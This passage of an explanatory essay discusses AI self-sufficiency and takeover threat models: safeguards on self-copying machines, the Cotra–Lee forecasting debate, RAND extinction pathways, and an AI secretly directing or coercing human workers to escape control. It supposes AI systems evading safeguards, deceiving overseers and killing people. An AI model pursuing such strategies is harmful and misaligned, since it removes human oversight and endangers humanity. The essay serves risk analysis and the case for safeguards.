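- **Somebody else could control the transmitter.** Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe", particularly when people directly control the central computer. An attacker or an AI that took over the computer would control every copier.
- **A machine could record the signal.** If engineers gave the copiers some memory for another purpose, a changed program could store the instructions and replay them after the signal stopped.
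- **Robots might need too much autonomy.** An order to move left works when every machine has the same part in the same place. In a mine, each robot would face different rocks and faults and would need its own sensors and plans. The more it could do without the signal, the less protection the signal would give.
- **Owners might remove the safeguard.** A lost connection would stop a whole factory. Its owner would want a stored copy of the design for the same reason that armies want drones that work through jamming.

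Stopping the copying also would not stop existing robots, unless they needed a signal to operate as well. The Foresight guidelines allow for this. They also suggest giving machines expiry dates and making them depend on an artificial ingredient, which would limit them in the same way as needing an imported chip. Using several of these measures together is safer than relying on one, provided that no single computer controls them all.

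### An AI that no longer needs people

An intelligent system might get round these safeguards deliberately. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described the most extreme case in a January 2026 post. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The copies in this definition are AI programs running on chips. Robots would be needed to maintain the power stations and data centres. The AI could at first run more copies on the same chips by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would need more chips. Robots would then have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations. No robot would need to copy itself on its own, as long as the industry as a whole could replace its machines and expand.

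Cotra says that AI clearly can't form a self-sufficient population yet. She thinks that one might exist within five years, and that one more likely than not will within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave a median estimate of 50 years. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

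### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee's main concern is durability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is of little use, however good its software is. He also expects a delay of 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities and a stock of 100 million or a billion affordable ones. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which drive along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them, and he thought they would soon be everywhere, but six years later they were still not widespread, although the company had grown a lot.

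Cotra replies that today's robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. If better AI made existing humanoids useful, it would already have many to control, and manufacturers would build more. Even if the number doubled only once a year, 50,000 humanoids could become about 51 million within her ten years.

The evidence since then supports each of them in part. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor. Shipments rose more than fivefold in the year to mid-2026. But he also said he would watch cost and ease of repair, and robot hands in heavy use still seem to last only weeks or months. At that rate, 51 million robots would need an enormous supply of new hands.

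Lee also argues that the work people still do is spread across many places. Someone has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a building to connect a cable, or free a machine at a mine in Chile. Even if robots do 99% of each job, a person has to be nearby for the rest. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots, while Lee thought the number of people needed was more likely to be in the tens of millions.

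A hypothetical example shows why their estimates differ so much. If 100,000 sites each need a person for 15 minutes a day, the work takes 25,000 hours a day, which about 3,100 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. But if the sites are too far apart to share workers, they need 100,000 people. People can therefore remain necessary at dispersed sites long after robots have taken over nearly all the work. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots that can handle unfamiliar jobs, so one at each site could replace the person on call.

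Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on unwritten know-how. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers know which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of that knowledge isn't in any manual.

Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also work out what was missing through reading and trial and error. Both answers are plausible for chip plants, where demand for AI chips gives companies a strong reason to automate. They are less convincing for the makers of obscure valves and chemicals, who have less to gain from recording what their workers know.

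Lee's estimate of 50 years relies heavily on how slowly earlier robots spread, but their makers didn't have AI that could do engineering research. Cotra's estimate of ten years requires software, robot hands, mines and chip plants to advance at almost the same time. She also allows that a very intelligent AI could bypass most of today's industry by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These would be something like Drexler's assemblers, but deliberately designed by an AI. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually, though he thinks it might take decades.

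### Forecasts about AI and forecasts about robots

Recent forecasts put very capable AI much closer than self-sufficient AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Once one exists, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

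Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They say they wrote the update quickly and may have made modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

These forecasts cover work done on computers. An AI that automated all office work could still have nobody to replace a failed electrical transformer. Robots need a separate forecast, and Denain and Rivière's depends on how fast people can build factories and make parts.

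Cotra separates the two in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, by asking how much output an industry would lose if its human workers disappeared. Farming would still lose all of it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. She expects AI research to pass this test within a couple of years, and the production of chips, power and robots to pass it later. She thinks the remaining task would then mostly be to build enough robots and put AI in control of them.

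If both sets of forecasts are roughly right, AI will still need people for physical work for several years after it can do nearly all intellectual work. AI could shorten this period by designing better robots, but factories and power stations would still take time to build.

### Would an AI have to wait before killing everyone?

Cotra argues that AI would have to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would destroy itself too. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. If people still supplied any of these, the AI would soon stop working once they were dead.

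This gives an AI with long-term goals a strong reason to wait, since it could achieve little after shutting down. But an AI with no interest in what happens afterwards wouldn't have that reason. A person who wanted everyone dead could give an AI that goal, and the AI might pursue it without regard for its own survival.

Michael Vermeer of RAND, who also led its paper on hijacked robots, gives a different reason why upkeep matters. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a 2025 RAND study of extinction risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. It concluded that an AI would need to survive without human support, because some people would survive the collapse of society and the AI would still have to find and kill them. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Even an AI that doesn't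 value its own existence would have to keep running until it had finished.

However, an AI might need to keep its hardware running for only a few years to finish the killing, while Cotra's definition requires indefinite growth. An AI with spare chips, some solar panels and a few thousand robots might manage those few years without being able to grow indefinitely. If 10% of its chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have half of them after six and a half years.

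The climate case could need far more physical work. RAND considered the mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases, which could make the Earth uninhabitable. According to passages quoted by The Sociable, nobody could do this on the necessary scale by accident, and an AI would have to hide it from people. Chemical plants also need constant maintenance, so the AI would need either robots or human workers who didn't know what the gases were for. RAND called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

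An AI could also conclude too early that it could manage without people. Lee's point about unwritten know-how is normally a reason to expect a long delay, but it also suggests this danger. An AI that had learned chip-making from manuals might not know which knowledge it was missing. It could then kill the people it still needed and fail a few years later.

An AI that relies on people is therefore less likely to cause human extinction deliberately while that reliance lasts, but it still might. Its reliance also wouldn't stop it from killing a large part of humanity and keeping the workers it needs.

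### Taking power with human workers

Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work, so she wants companies and governments to put safeguards in place before AI becomes self-sufficient. An AI might persuade or force people to build the robots and factories that would later make it independent. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, an AI does this in secret.

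In one version, people would wear cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do. They would need little training because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people would refuse to take part.

An AI's ability to escape human control depends heavily on how many people it still needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of workers. An AI could hardly guard or threaten that many without controlling governments and armies. If the number fell to a few thousand, it might need only a small group of willing helpers or prisoners. Cotra wants researchers to map every step in producing chips, power and robots, and count the people each step still requires. This count would give an earlier warning than the first robot factory without staff.

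An AI might not need to threaten anyone, though. Power-station workers already follow instructions from managers they have never met, and most would probably continue if an AI had quietly taken over the company and still paid them. Even those who knew might stay, because quitting alone would cost them their wages and change very little. Workers at the few plants that make irreplaceable equipment would have much more leverage. If everyone who builds and services the lithography machines for advanced chips refused to work, the AI would eventually be left with the chips it already had.
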